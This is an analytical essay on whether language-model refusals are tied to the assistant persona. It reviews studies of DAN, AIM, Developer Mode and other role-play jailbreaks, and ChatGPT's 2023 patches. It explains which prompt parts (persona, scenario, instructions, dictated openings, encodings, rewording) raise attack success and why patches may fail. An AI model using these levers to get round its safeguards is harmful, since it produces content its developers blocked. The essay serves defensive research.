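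Ordinary role-play prompts may do something similar. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026), four role-play wrappers cut average refusal rates from 41.0–99.4% to 0–10.4%. The paper compares the model's internal signal of harmfulness with and without the wrapper. When the wrapper turned a refusal into an answer, the two signals still agreed well at the words of the request (0.75 to 0.80) but hardly at all at the point where the assistant starts to reply (0.09 to 0.14). When the model still refused, agreement at the start of the reply was higher but modest (0.26 to 0.30).

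This is close to what we would expect if safety were tied to the assistant character, because the model still registers the harm and the signal weakens just where a speaker takes over. However, most of the comparisons also removed the model's usual system message, which may have contributed to the fall in refusals. The researchers also describe a pattern and do not claim to have found the mechanism behind it.

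The mechanism may also differ between kinds of model. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that the direction a role-play wrapper adds to the activations opposes the refusal direction in every non-transformer model tested, but is similar to it in the transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT. Boosting refusal and suppressing the persona together lowered the ASR to 17.5% in Falcon-Mamba, a non-transformer, but only from 86.0% to 51.0% in Mistral-7B, a transformer. The simplest explanation, that a persona prompt pushes directly against refusal, therefore fits the models that least resemble ChatGPT.

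If refusal habits belong to characters, some characters should make a model stricter. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) found that a "Safety Monitor" persona raised one model's refusals of jailbreak attempts from 53.2% to 70.9%. The paper instead attributes this to tuning, which teaches models to prioritize instructions at the start of the prompt. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that models with assigned personas initially answered more harmful requests than the same models without one, but also refused more harmless requests. Over long conversations, they moved closer to the no-persona baseline on harmful requests but refused more and more harmless ones. In a single case study by Lu and colleagues, a model playing a corrupt information broker returned to the assistant's range after a series of ordinary how-to questions, then refused the next harmful request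 in half of the reruns.

These results compare models before and after a prompt, without further training, so none of them is a transfer ratio. A model that loses its refusals in every new character could still learn to resist hundreds of characters from a patch against three.

### Refusals outside the assistant's lines

The strict form of the claim also requires the assistant's training to affect only the assistant character, but Marks and colleagues report cases where it affects other text too. When they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text with no conversation, just a heading and the opening of instructions for making a biological weapon, the model changed the subject every time. They also find that post-trained models in general strongly resist writing certain extremely harmful content, even outside the assistant's turns.

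In another test, the user says that a coin flip will decide between a task the model prefers and one it strongly disfavours, and the model has to continue the user's message. In one example, the model wrote that the coin landed on the preferred task 88% of the time and on the other 1% of the time. Across many variants, the model before post-training typically split about evenly.

One explanation they consider is "persona leakage", in which the assistant's traits spread to everything the model writes and perhaps to every character it plays. They also cite studies of internal features that exist only after post-training. Such features are rare (under 1% in one study), but they often relate to behaviours such as refusal.

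These observations count against the strict form but are compatible with the graded one. They also suggest that transfer may depend on the topic. A model might refuse to help with weapons in any persona but be reluctant to swear only when it speaks as the assistant. Averaging over all forbidden questions would hide this difference, so it makes sense to compute $T$ separately for each category of harm.

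### When a character counts as new

Both forms depend on being able to tell whether a character is new. Some prompts present DAN as ChatGPT's alter ego, and Developer Mode is presented as a setting of the same assistant. Suppose a patch stops DAN but Developer Mode still works. If Developer Mode is a new character, safety transferred poorly between characters. If it is the same assistant with a supposed setting changed, the refusals failed without a change of speaker, so character-bound safety can't be the reason. The training would still be narrow, but in the wording or claimed permissions it covers.

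It is tempting to treat a successful jailbreak as proof that the model has changed character. That would make character-bound safety true by definition.

The theory does not draw a clear line between the assistant and other personas either. In Marks and colleagues' account, post-training leaves a distribution over assistants rather than one consistent persona, and the conversation shifts that distribution further. They argue that jailbreaks that fill the prompt with examples of compliance work by providing overwhelming evidence that this particular assistant complies with everything. A prompt can thus change the assistant's behavior without introducing a different character. They list "What, precisely, is a persona?" as an open question.

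A tester can choose from at least three criteria. The character's name in the prompt is the easiest to check but the least reliable, since users can rename a character without changing anything else.

The model's description of itself is better evidence of which character it is playing. Lu and colleagues had a judge label replies as full, partial or no role-play, but full role-play meant that the model never mentioned being an AI. DAN is an AI in most tellings, so even a perfectly convincing DAN might count as only partial role-play. A later experiment in the same paper has more suitable categories, including one for replies in which the model gives itself an invented software-like name. Developer Mode would probably fall between that category and the ordinary assistant.

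The third criterion is the distance between characters in the model's activations, which the tester can determine before the patch, as the graded form requires. Distance along the Assistant Axis alone isn't enough. Lu and colleagues found that an angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, yet the demon gives more harmful replies. Across their roles, position on the axis had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful replies in the next turn, so it accounts for between 15% and 27% of the variation. A tester should compare the full activation patterns of two characters. Even then, one character can have two positions, because the researchers kept separate averages for when the model played a role fully and when it played it only partly.

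### A patch that teaches the assistant to decline the part

Even with the characters sorted out, a high transfer ratio would not refute character-bound safety. A patch against DAN might teach the model any of these lessons about the assistant:

- The assistant does not become DAN.
- The assistant does not become any character who is free of its rules.
- The assistant does not take on other characters at all.

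The second and third lessons would protect against characters that the patch never included, although every refusal would still belong to the assistant.

Refusals of DAN prompts can't tell the model which lesson is right. Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, whose method trains a model to adopt a "safe role", use Bayes' rule to choose training questions, and their reasoning applies here. A reply says a lot about a role only if other roles would have replied differently. Call the first lesson "narrow" and the second "broad". Both predict that the assistant refuses the DAN prompt, so

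$$\frac{P(\text{narrow} \mid x, y)}{P(\text{broad} \mid x, y)} = \frac{P(y \mid x, \text{narrow})}{P(y \mid x, \text{broad})} \cdot \frac{P(\text{narrow})}{P(\text{broad})} \approx \frac{P(\text{narrow})}{P(\text{broad})}$$

The patch doesn't change the odds set by pretraining and earlier training. Harmless role-play in the training mix would lower the odds of the third lesson, and refusals under many unrelated characters would lower the odds of the first.

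Persona selection seems to suggest that a model trained to refuse one jailbreak persona will learn to refuse others. Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would give a particular reply to a particular message. Someone who refuses to be talked into a lawless alter ego probably has firm principles. Hardly anyone in human writing rejects one such persona because of its name and then accepts the next. A transfer ratio near 0 would therefore count slightly against persona selection, the theory that best supports character-bound safety. It would fit better with a model that had learned to recognise the text of a prompt.

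A defender could still explain either result, which is a general weakness of the view. One commenter on the persona selection post objected that its supporters could have told an equally plausible story if most of the evidence had come out the other way, and asked for surprising predictions made in advance. Marks and colleagues replied with the example of a model that was trained to use archaic bird names and then began to answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century. The commenter admitted that this was harder to explain away. Nobody in the exchange offered a prediction about patches.

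A tester can distinguish refusals to play a character from refusals made in character by recording whether the model took on the character in each chat and whether it answered the question. Suppose that before a patch the model plays a held-out character in 90 of 100 chats and answers in 80 of those. After the patch, it plays the character in 11 chats and answers in 10. The ASR has fallen by 70 points, so if it fell by as much for the patched characters, $T$ is 1. But the share of in-character chats that end in an answer was 89% before the patch and is 91% after it. The patch transferred because the assistant now declines to play the character, and if a variant got the model to accept the character again, the model would answer about as often as it did before the patch.

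If a model accepts a persona and still refuses, that would be evidence against the view that its safety is tied to the assistant character. ChatGPT did this in exchanges in February 2023, when it played DAN but held back "even as DAN."

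## Other explanations of the same history

If ChatGPT could refuse while playing DAN, something other than the choice of character must affect whether a model answers. Three other explanations of the patches and their failures give the character little or no role. Patches may teach the model to refuse only particular wordings. The character may be incidental, with each new prompt pitting the instruction to comply against the training to refuse in a different way. Or patches may protect fairly well against new characters, but so many people try new prompts that somebody still succeeds.

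### Patches that recognise a text

When a developer adds a known persona prompt to the refusal-training data, training favours anything that helps the model distinguish that prompt from ordinary requests. Users copied popular prompts almost word for word, so each family of prompts has stock sentences that make it easy to recognise. A model that refuses whenever those sentences appear fits the data as well as a model that has learned to refuse in any role.

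The stock sentences also distinguish persona prompts from harmless fiction much better than role-play does, so a model can learn to refuse based on those sentences. An input classifier trained on collected prompts can learn the same shortcut. A developer can weaken it by putting harmless questions inside the persona prompts and training the model to answer them, because the stock sentences then no longer predict a refusal.

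If patches work this way, DAN can return as soon as someone rephrases the prompt. Liu, Deng and colleagues take roughly this view in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023), arguing that OpenAI's rules against jailbreak prompts can't end jailbreaking because people can express the same meaning in many ways. They tested 78 prompts from the JailbreakChat website on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, asking 40 forbidden questions five times each with every prompt.

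Four of the prompts were versions of DAN, and the paper reports how many times each succeeded, apparently out of 200 attempts. These counts make the older version look more effective than it was, because in two of the eight categories of question (political campaigning and high-risk government decisions), all 78 prompts succeeded on every attempt and GPT-4 answered even without a jailbreak prompt. The last column below leaves out the 50 attempts in those two categories.

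| Version | Successes in 200 attempts | Successes outside the two unrestricted categories |
|---|---|---|
| DAN 5.0 | 93 | 43 of 150 (29%) |
| DAN 7.0 | 196 | 146 of 150 (97%) |
| DAN 8.6 | 197 | 147 of 150 (98%) |
| DAN 9.0 | 200 | 150 of 150 (100%) |

All four versions have the same character, so a patch that taught the model to refuse when playing DAN should have weakened them all. Liu and colleagues say the results differ because OpenAI became aware of the older prompts and started to ban them.

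Patching is an inference, and other explanations also fit the data. The researchers didn't test DAN 5.0 on an earlier model, so we don't know that it ever worked better, and journalists who tried it when it was new had trouble with it. The paper dates three of the four versions to 25 February 2023, three weeks after DAN 5.0 appeared on Reddit, so these are probably the dates when the website listed the prompts. The later versions may also have added new devices instead of only rewording the old prompt. A better test is to reword old prompts and change nothing else. Shen and colleagues did this on a late-2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 and found that rewording partly restored the prompts' success.

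### Pressure to comply

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, trace jailbreaks to two weaknesses in safety training, one of which they call competing objectives. Developers train a chatbot to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and these goals can conflict. A jailbreak can force the model to choose between a harmful answer and a reply that the rest of its training penalises heavily, such as one that ignores a harmless-looking instruction.

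*Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* uses DAN as an example. The prompt gives detailed instructions for playing the character, which engage the model's training to follow instructions. It also dictates how replies begin, and in the text the model learned from, a refusal rarely follows such an opening. In that analysis, DAN's name and backstory matter only as a means of applying these pressures.

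An example with invented numbers illustrates the argument. Suppose that a model complies when the pressure to comply exceeds 10, and that a persona prompt gets 4 points from its character, 4 from its rules and 3 from its format, for a total of 11. A patch reduces the character's contribution to 1, so the total falls to 8 and the model refuses. A user then writes a prompt with a different character, also worth 1, but with rules worth 7, and the total is 11 again. An observer would see one character blocked and another succeed, although both contribute 1 point and only the rules differ.

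Wei and colleagues tested the idea on 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing. GPT-4 answered 3% of them when asked plainly. Telling it to begin its reply with an agreeable phrase raised this to 22%, but a neutral greeting in place of that phrase raised it only to 6%. Telling it not to use the usual phrases of a refusal raised it to 25%, and reversing those rules lowered it to 0%. Neither prompt included a character, so instructions like these can get answers without a persona. The effects are small in absolute terms, since 25% is eight requests.

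Character-bound safety could also explain the effect of the dictated opening. The opening sounded like a cartoon villain, and a model that infers its character from the text so far would treat that as evidence about who is speaking, whereas a neutral greeting gives no such evidence. The comparison therefore fits both explanations.

The results for the prompt known as Evil Confidant are also ambiguous. GPT-4 answered none of the 32 requests when the researchers sent the prompt as a user message, but 53% when they moved the same instructions into the system prompt. The character was the same, which seems to favour competing instructions as the explanation, since a model may give more weight to instructions in the system prompt. But in the system prompt, Evil Confidant also replaced the line that introduces the model as a helpful assistant, which may have made it easier for the model to adopt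 another character.

GPT-4 answered a harmless question about a mythical creature when the Evil Confidant prompt was sent as a user message. Its refusals of the harmful requests therefore can't have come from a filter that blocked the prompt's text regardless of the question. This is evidence against the wording explanation for this prompt, though weak because it rests on one question.

### How much the character adds

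Nearly all popular jailbreak prompts include a character, so there are few prompts without one to compare them with. Liu and colleagues' counts imply that 70 of their 78 prompts used character role-play and only two involved no pretence. They say pretending is common partly because it only requires a change of context, whereas other methods take technical knowledge.

*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* provides the missing comparison. It divides each of four role-play prompts into a persona, a scenario, and closing instructions about the task and the output, then tests all eight combinations of these parts on three small open models. Every test uses the same system-message policy, which removes a weakness of the paper's comparison of whole prompts.

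| Parts of the prompt included | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| None | 13.9% |
| Persona | 17.7% |
| Scenario | 19.3% |
| Instructions | 26.4% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% |
| Persona and instructions | 50.9% |
| Scenario and instructions | 65.8% |
| All three | 80.2% |

The persona did very little alone, and the prompts worked well without it, which supports the view that it is incidental. However, it added 31 percentage points when combined with the scenario and 24.5 when combined with the instructions. Averaged over the six possible orders of adding the three parts, the persona accounts for about 15 points of the 66-point rise, or almost a quarter, compared with 24 for the scenario and 27 for the instructions.

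If a model complies once the total pressure passes a threshold, we would expect parts of a prompt to have little effect alone and a large effect together. The experiment is weak evidence about DAN, though, because its prompts set requests in academic threat analysis, military intelligence, an authorised security exercise and historical case studies. None of them includes a character who is free of all rules, and a scenario about military intelligence still implies a role after the researchers remove the persona. DAN's character may well matter more than the personas in these prompts.

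### Claude v1.3 and role-play

The competing-instructions explanation predicts that a developer can train a model to resist one source of pressure and still have it fail under another. Claude v1.3, which Anthropic announced on 18 April 2023, was a natural test case for Wei and colleagues, who cite evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play.

The table gives the share of the 32 harmful requests that each model answered, and whether Claude also answered the harmless question. The last row gives each model's highest share among prompts without a named character. The prompts behind those results combined several techniques, including an encoding that disguised the request.

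| Prompt | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | Claude's answer to the harmless question |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 75% | 0% | Failed |
| Developer Mode | 53% | 0% | Correct |
| Developer Mode with a rant | 50% | 9% | Correct |
| Evil Confidant | 0% | 0% | Failed |
| Best combination without a named character | 94% | 84% | Correct |

The paper's main text slightly overstates the result. It reports a 0% success rate for all the role-play attacks and says Claude refused the harmless question under them. The detailed results show a 9% success rate for one Developer Mode prompt, and Claude answered the harmless question correctly under both Developer Mode prompts.

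Claude resisted four persona prompts that featured different characters and, apart from the two Developer Mode versions, different wording. The researchers chose the prompts that ranked highest on JailbreakChat on 13 April, five days before the announcement, so Anthropic could easily have had all four. Claude's resistance would be good evidence that protection spreads between characters if Anthropic had trained on only some of the prompts, but we can't assume that it did.

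Under Developer Mode, Claude answered the harmless question correctly but refused at least 91% of the harmful requests, so its refusals depended on the request. Under AIM and Evil Confidant it failed on the harmless question, which is closer to what we would expect if it had learned to reject those texts or refuse to play those roles. One model may therefore have learned different kinds of lesson from different prompts.

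Wei and colleagues conclude that targeted training is insufficient, since at least one of their 28 attacks succeeded for every request. That doesn't show that a new persona succeeded, because the successful attacks mostly relied on disguise. The two simple pressure prompts worked on Claude only 0% and 16% of the time. Encoding the request worked 38% of the time, and adding both kinds of pressure raised this to 66%. Pressure therefore still helped, but mostly in combination with a weakness that role-play training had not addressed. A model can be broadly protected against personas and still be vulnerable to other methods.

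The other weakness the paper describes is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can acquire abilities in areas where it never learned to refuse. GPT-3.5 mostly failed to understand the encoded requests, whereas GPT-4 understood them and gave harmful answers to 34%. The wording explanation and character-bound safety are both special cases of this problem. They differ on whether safety training covered too few kinds of text or too few speakers.

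The two weaknesses have since become a common way to explain jailbreaks, with varying degrees of caution:

- *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024), a survey, treats them as the established reasons why jailbreaks succeed.
- *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls them a "prominent hypothesis", considers the causes insufficiently understood, and refines the idea by asking which domains of language each stage of training covered.
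- *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) interprets mismatched generalization as overfitting, where safety training learns the patterns in its limited data and fails on unfamiliar ones. The paper tests whether techniques that a model resists separately can succeed in combination.

The more cautious descriptions are closer to the original paper. Wei and colleagues could not see how OpenAI or Anthropic had trained their models, and claimed only "indirect confirmation" of their hypotheses.

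### Many users and a small chance of success

Under the search explanation, a patch may generalize well. Even if it stops 98% of new persona prompts, the public will still hear about the other 2%.

Let $q$ be the probability that a new prompt works on the patched model, and $N$ the number of new prompts that people try. If the prompts succeed or fail independently, the probability that all of them fail is $(1-q)^N$, so the probability that at least one works is

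$$P = 1-(1-q)^N$$

| Chance that one prompt works | 50 prompts | 200 prompts | 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $q = 0.5$ | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| $q = 0.02$ | 64% | 98% | nearly 100% |
| $q = 0.002$ | 10% | 33% | 86% |

If a patch lets through one prompt in fifty, 200 attempts will almost certainly produce a public failure. If it lets through one in 500, the chance of a failure falls to about a third, but 1,000 attempts raise it back to 86%. These are modest numbers of attempts, given that hundreds of accounts had shared jailbreak prompts by the end of 2023 and that people whose attempts failed had little reason to share them.

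A single public success can be almost no evidence that patches are narrow. Suppose that half of all new persona prompts work if patches are narrow ($q = 0.5$) and one in fifty works if they are broad ($q = 0.02$). After 200 attempts, at least one success is nearly certain if patches are narrow and 98% likely if they are broad, so a success is only about 1.02 times as likely if patches are narrow. Knowing the number of failures would settle the question, because narrow patches would give about 100 failures and broad ones about 196.

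The number of successes still depends on what counts as an attempt and a success. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent open models each request 100 times without changing it. Every request succeeded at least once when they judged success by keywords, but only half did under a stricter evaluator. So someone who regenerates a reply until it looks like a success and posts the screenshot may not have found a weakness in the patch.

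### When attempts are not independent

Real attempts depend on one another in several ways, some of which make a public success less likely and some more.

Copying makes at least one success less likely. Suppose the 200 prompts are 10 templates with 20 near-copies each, and all the copies of a template succeed or fail together. There are then only 10 independent attempts, and with $q = 0.02$ the probability of at least one success drops from 98% to 18%. Since users mostly adapted existing texts, the number of independent attempts is probably much smaller than the number of prompts.

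A shared weakness in the patch has a similar effect. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the patch blocks every prompt and a 50% chance that it has a hole that lets through 4% of them. On average, a prompt still has a 2% chance of working. But the probability of at least one success in 200 attempts is only about 50%, because more attempts don't help if there is no hole.

The results of Wei and colleagues include an example of dependence between attacks. On a larger set of 317 requests, their three best attacks got harmful answers from GPT-4 93%, 86% and 86% of the time. If the failures were independent, all three attacks would fail on about 0.14% of requests. But for about 4% of requests, every attack failed, so the three must have tended to fail on the same difficult requests. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) describes the general pattern for repeated attempts, in which the chance that every attempt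 fails shrinks exponentially for a single request but more slowly over a mixture of easy and hard requests.

Learning has the opposite effect, because users who build on what worked should do better in later attempts than in earlier ones. If the first prompt has a 0.2% chance of success and each failure adds 0.01 percentage points to the next prompt's chance, the 200th attempt still has only about a 2.2% chance. But the probability of at least one success in 200 attempts is 91%, compared with 33% if nobody learns. Even a strong patch may not last long if users share what they learn.

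### The missing failures

Estimating $q$ requires a record of failed attempts, which the public history mostly lacks. Users drop prompts that don't work, so the prompts researchers find are disproportionately ones that worked.

The research samples have this bias too. Liu and colleagues drew all their prompts from a site devoted to jailbreaks, and Wei and colleagues took the site's most popular ones. High success rates in these samples show how well the selected prompts work, but provide almost no evidence of how many others failed.

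The closest thing to an estimate of $q$ comes from Shen and colleagues, who tested 129 lesser-known prompts on successive snapshots. Three lesser-known prompts still had an attack success rate (ASR) above 80% on the November 2023 snapshot. If those three are among the 129, the share is about 2.3%, close to the 2% in the example above. This is only a rough guide, because most of these prompts predate the update and weren't designed to get around it, and some use methods other than personas.

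The search explanation is compatible with each of the others, since it doesn't explain why the few successful prompts succeed. They might have new wording, stronger pressure or an unfamiliar character. If the search explanation is right, their existence doesn't show that most new prompts succeed, and the transfer ratio could still be close to 1.

### What each explanation predicts

A tester can distinguish these explanations by patching a model against one persona prompt, then trying several kinds of variants of that prompt, as well as the original prompt with a harmless question inside it.

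The most useful variants change only the character or only the wording, because character-bound safety and the wording explanation predict opposite results for them. The search explanation differs from both in how often variants should work, so the tester needs to try many variants of each kind and count the ones that fail.

Asking a harmless question within the persona prompt is the best check for a patch that recognises the prompt's text, but a refusal doesn't prove that the patch works this way. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, researchers edited models' internal states to cancel the effect of the roleplay scenario. This restored refusals of harmful requests, but it also raised refusals of harmless ones by 33.5 points in a Llama model and 87.4 in a Gemma model. A patch that counteracts a prompt's pressure without recognising its text could therefore also block harmless questions.

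The table gives the strict form of each explanation. "Works" means the prompt succeeds about as often as it did before the patch. The entries for character-bound safety apply to a model that learned to refuse one character, since a model that learned to refuse to play any character would block all the harmful variants.

| Explanation | Patched character, reworded | New character, similar wording | New character, new wording | Harmless question in the patched prompt |
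|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character-bound safety | Blocked | Works | Works | Answered, perhaps after declining the part |
| Patches attach to wording | Works | Blocked, unless the name was the cue | Works | Refused |
| Competing instructions | Blocked, unless the new wording adds pressure | Blocked | Works if it applies enough pressure in a way the patch missed | Answered, unless the patch resists the pressure itself |
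| Broad protection and many users | Usually blocked, with rare successes | Usually blocked, with rare successes | Usually blocked, with rare successes | No clear prediction |

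## What ChatGPT's 2023 updates did to known and lesser-known prompts

Testing those predictions requires control over what goes into a patch, which only OpenAI had for ChatGPT in 2023. Several outside groups instead put the same prompts to successive versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and compared the answers. The well-known success counts for successive versions of DAN are not a comparison of this kind, though they resemble one.

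### Four versions of DAN on one model

DAN 5.0 succeeded in 93 of 200 attempts and DAN 9.0 in all 200, a rise that Liu and colleagues attribute to OpenAI banning the older versions. The figures would support this if each version had been tested on the ChatGPT model in use the week it came out. But the researchers collected their prompts up to 27 April 2023 and then ran all 78 in one experiment, so they almost certainly tested the four DAN versions on the same model.

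The DAN counts probably describe GPT-3.5. The researchers also tested GPT-4 and don't say which model the counts come from. But their table of results by prompt type lists 12,236 successes for role-play prompts alone, more than the 11,638 that all 78 prompts achieved on GPT-4. The table therefore can't describe GPT-4, and the DAN counts appear to come from the same analysis.

A rising series can also appear without any patches. Suppose that users keep drafting new versions of a prompt, that the success rate of each draft is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100%, and that someone publishes a draft only if it beats the best version so far. The expected success rate of the $n$-th published version is then

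$$E[s_n] = 1 - 2^{-n}$$

because each new record closes, on average, half of the remaining gap to 100%. The first four published versions would average 50%, 75%, 87.5% and about 94%, on a model that never changed. The JailbreakChat website, where Liu and colleagues found their prompts, probably strengthened the effect. People submit a new prompt because it works that day, whereas an old one can stay on the page long after it has stopped working.

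Running DAN 5.0 on an older model could show whether the prompt had ever worked better, but the earliest GPT-3.5 snapshot that researchers used for such comparisons dates from 1 March 2023, almost four weeks after DAN 5.0 appeared on Reddit. If OpenAI banned the prompt in February, the March snapshot would already include the ban.

### AIM between March and June 2023

Chen and colleagues compared models before and after the updates, using a single persona. They wrote 100 sensitive questions that a chatbot should not answer directly and asked them of the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, first alone and then with the AIM prompt attached. AIM casts the model as an amoral chatbot inside a story. It had more user votes than any other prompt on JailbreakChat, so OpenAI very likely knew about it. The researchers set the models so that their answers would vary little between runs,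 and labelled every response by hand.

| Model and version | Answered when asked plainly | Answered with AIM |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 21% | 78% |
| GPT-4, June | 5% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 2% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 8% | 96% |

GPT-4's answer rate under AIM fell by 47 points, far more than chance would produce with 100 questions. GPT-3.5's rate hardly changed. GPT-4's March rate is close to the 75% that Wei and colleagues measured for AIM on their own 32 requests.

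A general tightening of GPT-4, with no special attention to AIM, could explain the whole fall in the rate of answers under AIM, so it doesn't follow that OpenAI patched AIM in GPT-4 and neglected to do so in GPT-3.5. GPT-4 also became stricter when no prompt was attached, with the odds of a plain answer falling from 21:79 to 5:95, a factor of about five. If the odds under AIM had fallen by the same factor, the rate would have dropped from 78% to about 41%. It actually fell to 31%, but the June figure for plain questions rests on only five answers, so the difference between 41% and 31% could easily be noise.

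Other results in the paper support this explanation. Chen and colleagues gave the models 1,506 mostly harmless questions from public opinion polls. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of them in March but 22.1% in June, often declining on the grounds that an AI has no personal opinions. GPT-3.5 answered nearly all of them in both months. AIM therefore lost its effect only on the model that had become more reluctant to answer questions in general.

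GPT-4 had also become worse at following instructions. In March it obeyed 99.5% of requests to give an answer in a particular format, and in June 0.5%, mostly because it capitalised a letter that should have been lower case. In a more relevant test, the model was told not to apologise or mention being an AI when it replied to the sensitive questions. It complied 74% of the time in March and 19% in June. In the experiments by Wei and colleagues, telling GPT-4 not to use the usual refusal phrases was enough to raise the share of harmful requests it answered from 3% to 25%. A model that ignores such bans is harder to jailbreak this way, so AIM may have become somewhat less effective as a side effect of changes unrelated to safety.

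That would fit the competing-instructions explanation, but only weakly. The experiment tested only one character, in one wording, so it can't show whether the June version of GPT-4 had become better at resisting AIM's text, AIM's character or personas in general.

### Three snapshots and 184 prompts

Shen and colleagues ran a much larger comparison on three official GPT-3.5 snapshots, dated 1 March, 13 June and 6 November 2023. They used two groups of prompts:

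- 55 prompts from the eleven large communities. For each community, the researchers took the earliest prompt, the latest, the most typical and two at random.
- 129 prompts drawn at random from the remaining, smaller communities.

The researchers had GPT-4 write 390 forbidden questions, which they then reviewed. They asked each question five times with every prompt, giving 1,950 replies per prompt for each snapshot.

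| Snapshot | Baseline ASR | Average ASR, 55 prompts from large communities | Average ASR, 129 prompts from small communities | Best prompt, large | Best prompt, small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 41.0% | 68.5% | 64.4% | 99.8% | 100% |
| 13 June | 41.3% | 67.1% | 61.4% | 99.7% | 100% |
| 6 November | 41.6% | 10.3% | 16.2% | 47.7% | 86.7% |

GPT-3.5's responses to jailbreak prompts barely changed between the March and June snapshots. The snapshots show hardly any sign that OpenAI was patching the model against each new persona in those months, as the usual account of an arms race suggests it was.

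By contrast, *GPTFUZZER* (2023), a paper on automated jailbreak testing, reports that most jailbreak templates succeeded much less often on the June version of GPT-3.5 than on the March version. It tested 77 templates that people had written and shared online, using 100 harmful questions. On the March version, an average of 51.55 templates succeeded, or 67%, which is very close to the March figure of Shen and colleagues. (The paper labels the June version "0631", a date that doesn't exist and is presumably a slip for 0613.)

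The age of the prompts may explain some of the disagreement. The 77 templates seem to come from JailbreakChat, which stopped updating after May 2023, so all of them would have been available to OpenAI before the June snapshot. At least 14 of the 55 prompts from the large communities date from after 13 June, since nine of the eleven communities were still growing then and another had not yet started. OpenAI could not have trained the June snapshot on those 14.

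This can't be the whole explanation, because up to 41 of the 55 prompts were older. If most of those had lost much of their effect, the average would have fallen by more than 1.4 points. The two studies also judged success differently, and AIM, a very popular prompt, still scored 96% on the June version. The June update may have weakened some public prompts, but it does not seem to have stopped the method from working. *GPTFUZZER* still found at least one working template for each of its 100 questions on that version.

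The change in November was much larger. Of the 55 prompts from large communities, 39 fell below an ASR of 10%, including the most effective ones on the earlier snapshots. Because the baseline did not change, this looks like a patch against jailbreak prompts rather than a general tightening of safeguards.

### A ratio of 0.80

The two groups allow something like a transfer ratio. The large communities contained the famous prompts, which had circulated for months on Reddit and in the press, so OpenAI presumably knew them. The smaller communities had spread, on average, to only two sources through two accounts. If we treat the large communities as patched and the small ones as held out, the ratio of their falls from June to November is

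$$T \approx \frac{61.4 - 16.2}{67.1 - 10.3} = \frac{45.2}{56.8} \approx 0.80$$

Starting from March instead gives 0.83. Since the small communities also started a little lower, it is reasonable to compare the share of its June success that each group lost. The large communities lost 85% and the small ones 74%, a small-to-large ratio of 0.87.

On any of these measures, little-known prompts lost most of their effectiveness at the same time as the well-known ones. This is close to what we would expect if the patch generalised well, and hard to reconcile with a patch that only recognised the exact texts of a few famous prompts.

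The calculation assumes, however, that OpenAI had not directly patched the prompts in the small communities, and nobody outside the company knows whether that is true. Shen and colleagues found these prompts by searching public forums, websites, and Discord servers open to anyone with an invitation. OpenAI could have done the same, and it also had the ChatGPT conversations in which people used the prompts, which outside researchers did not have.

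Suppose that a share $s$ of the small-community prompts was in OpenAI's patch data and fell as much as the large communities did. The rest fell by only $T'$ times as much. The observed ratio is then $s + (1-s)T'$, so

$$T' = \frac{0.80 - s}{1 - s}$$

| Share of small-community prompts in the patch data | Transfer to the remaining prompts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.80 |
| 25% | 0.73 |
| 50% | 0.59 |
| 75% | 0.18 |
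| 80% | 0 |

Transfer stays substantial unless OpenAI had collected well over half of the obscure prompts, which would have been a large but reasonable effort for a company that can see its own traffic. The table also assumes that OpenAI patched every prompt in the large communities. If it patched only some of them, the patched prompts probably fell by more than the group's average, and true transfer would be lower than the table shows.

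The two groups may also be more alike than they appear, because the communities are based on the prompts' text rather than their characters. Some of the 129 prompts may feature DAN or use sentences from a DAN prompt, and a patch that recognised either would catch them without generalising to a new character. Others may not involve a character at all, because the collection includes every kind of jailbreak. No published version of the November result separates personas from other methods, or new characters from old ones.

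Five of the large communities had a latest prompt dated after 6 November 2023, the most recent from 18 December, and the test included the latest prompt from every community. None of those five communities can have an ASR above 47.7% on the November snapshot, since that was the maximum for the whole group, although OpenAI can't have trained that snapshot on prompts written after its release.

These five may not be truly held out, for two reasons. First, each belongs to a community because its text resembles older prompts there, so the snapshot could have recognised the shared sentences. Second, the protection may have come from a filter in front of the model rather than from the model's weights, and OpenAI could have updated that filter to catch the December prompts before the researchers tested them.

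### Below the baseline

The November figures for both groups are far below the baseline, so by then attaching a jailbreak prompt made GPT-3.5 less likely to answer a forbidden question. It answered 41.6% of the questions when the researchers asked them plainly, and 10.3% when they attached a prompt from a large community.

If the patch had taught the model to refuse in every role as it refuses by default, the ASR would have settled near 41.6%, about 25 points below the June level. The ASR for the large communities' prompts instead fell by 57 points, to an average of 10.3%, so more than half of the drop consists of refusals that the assistant would not have made if asked plainly. GPT-3.5 had originally answered nearly every question about political lobbying and four in five about financial advice, and with an average this low, it could be answering very few of them under these prompts.

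Whatever changed in November therefore reacted to the prompt and not only to the question. Shen and colleagues confirmed this by putting harmless questions, such as what 1 + 1 equals, into the blocked prompts. The November snapshot refused those too, which led the researchers to hypothesize an undisclosed safeguard.

This is the most informative of the November results, because no version of character-bound safety naturally predicts it. A model whose refusals belong to the assistant character might decline to become DAN, but it would have no reason to decline a sum. It could refuse the role and still give the answer. An input classifier that recognises the prompt would block the message whatever question it contained, and a model that had learned to refuse whenever certain sentences appeared would refuse it too.

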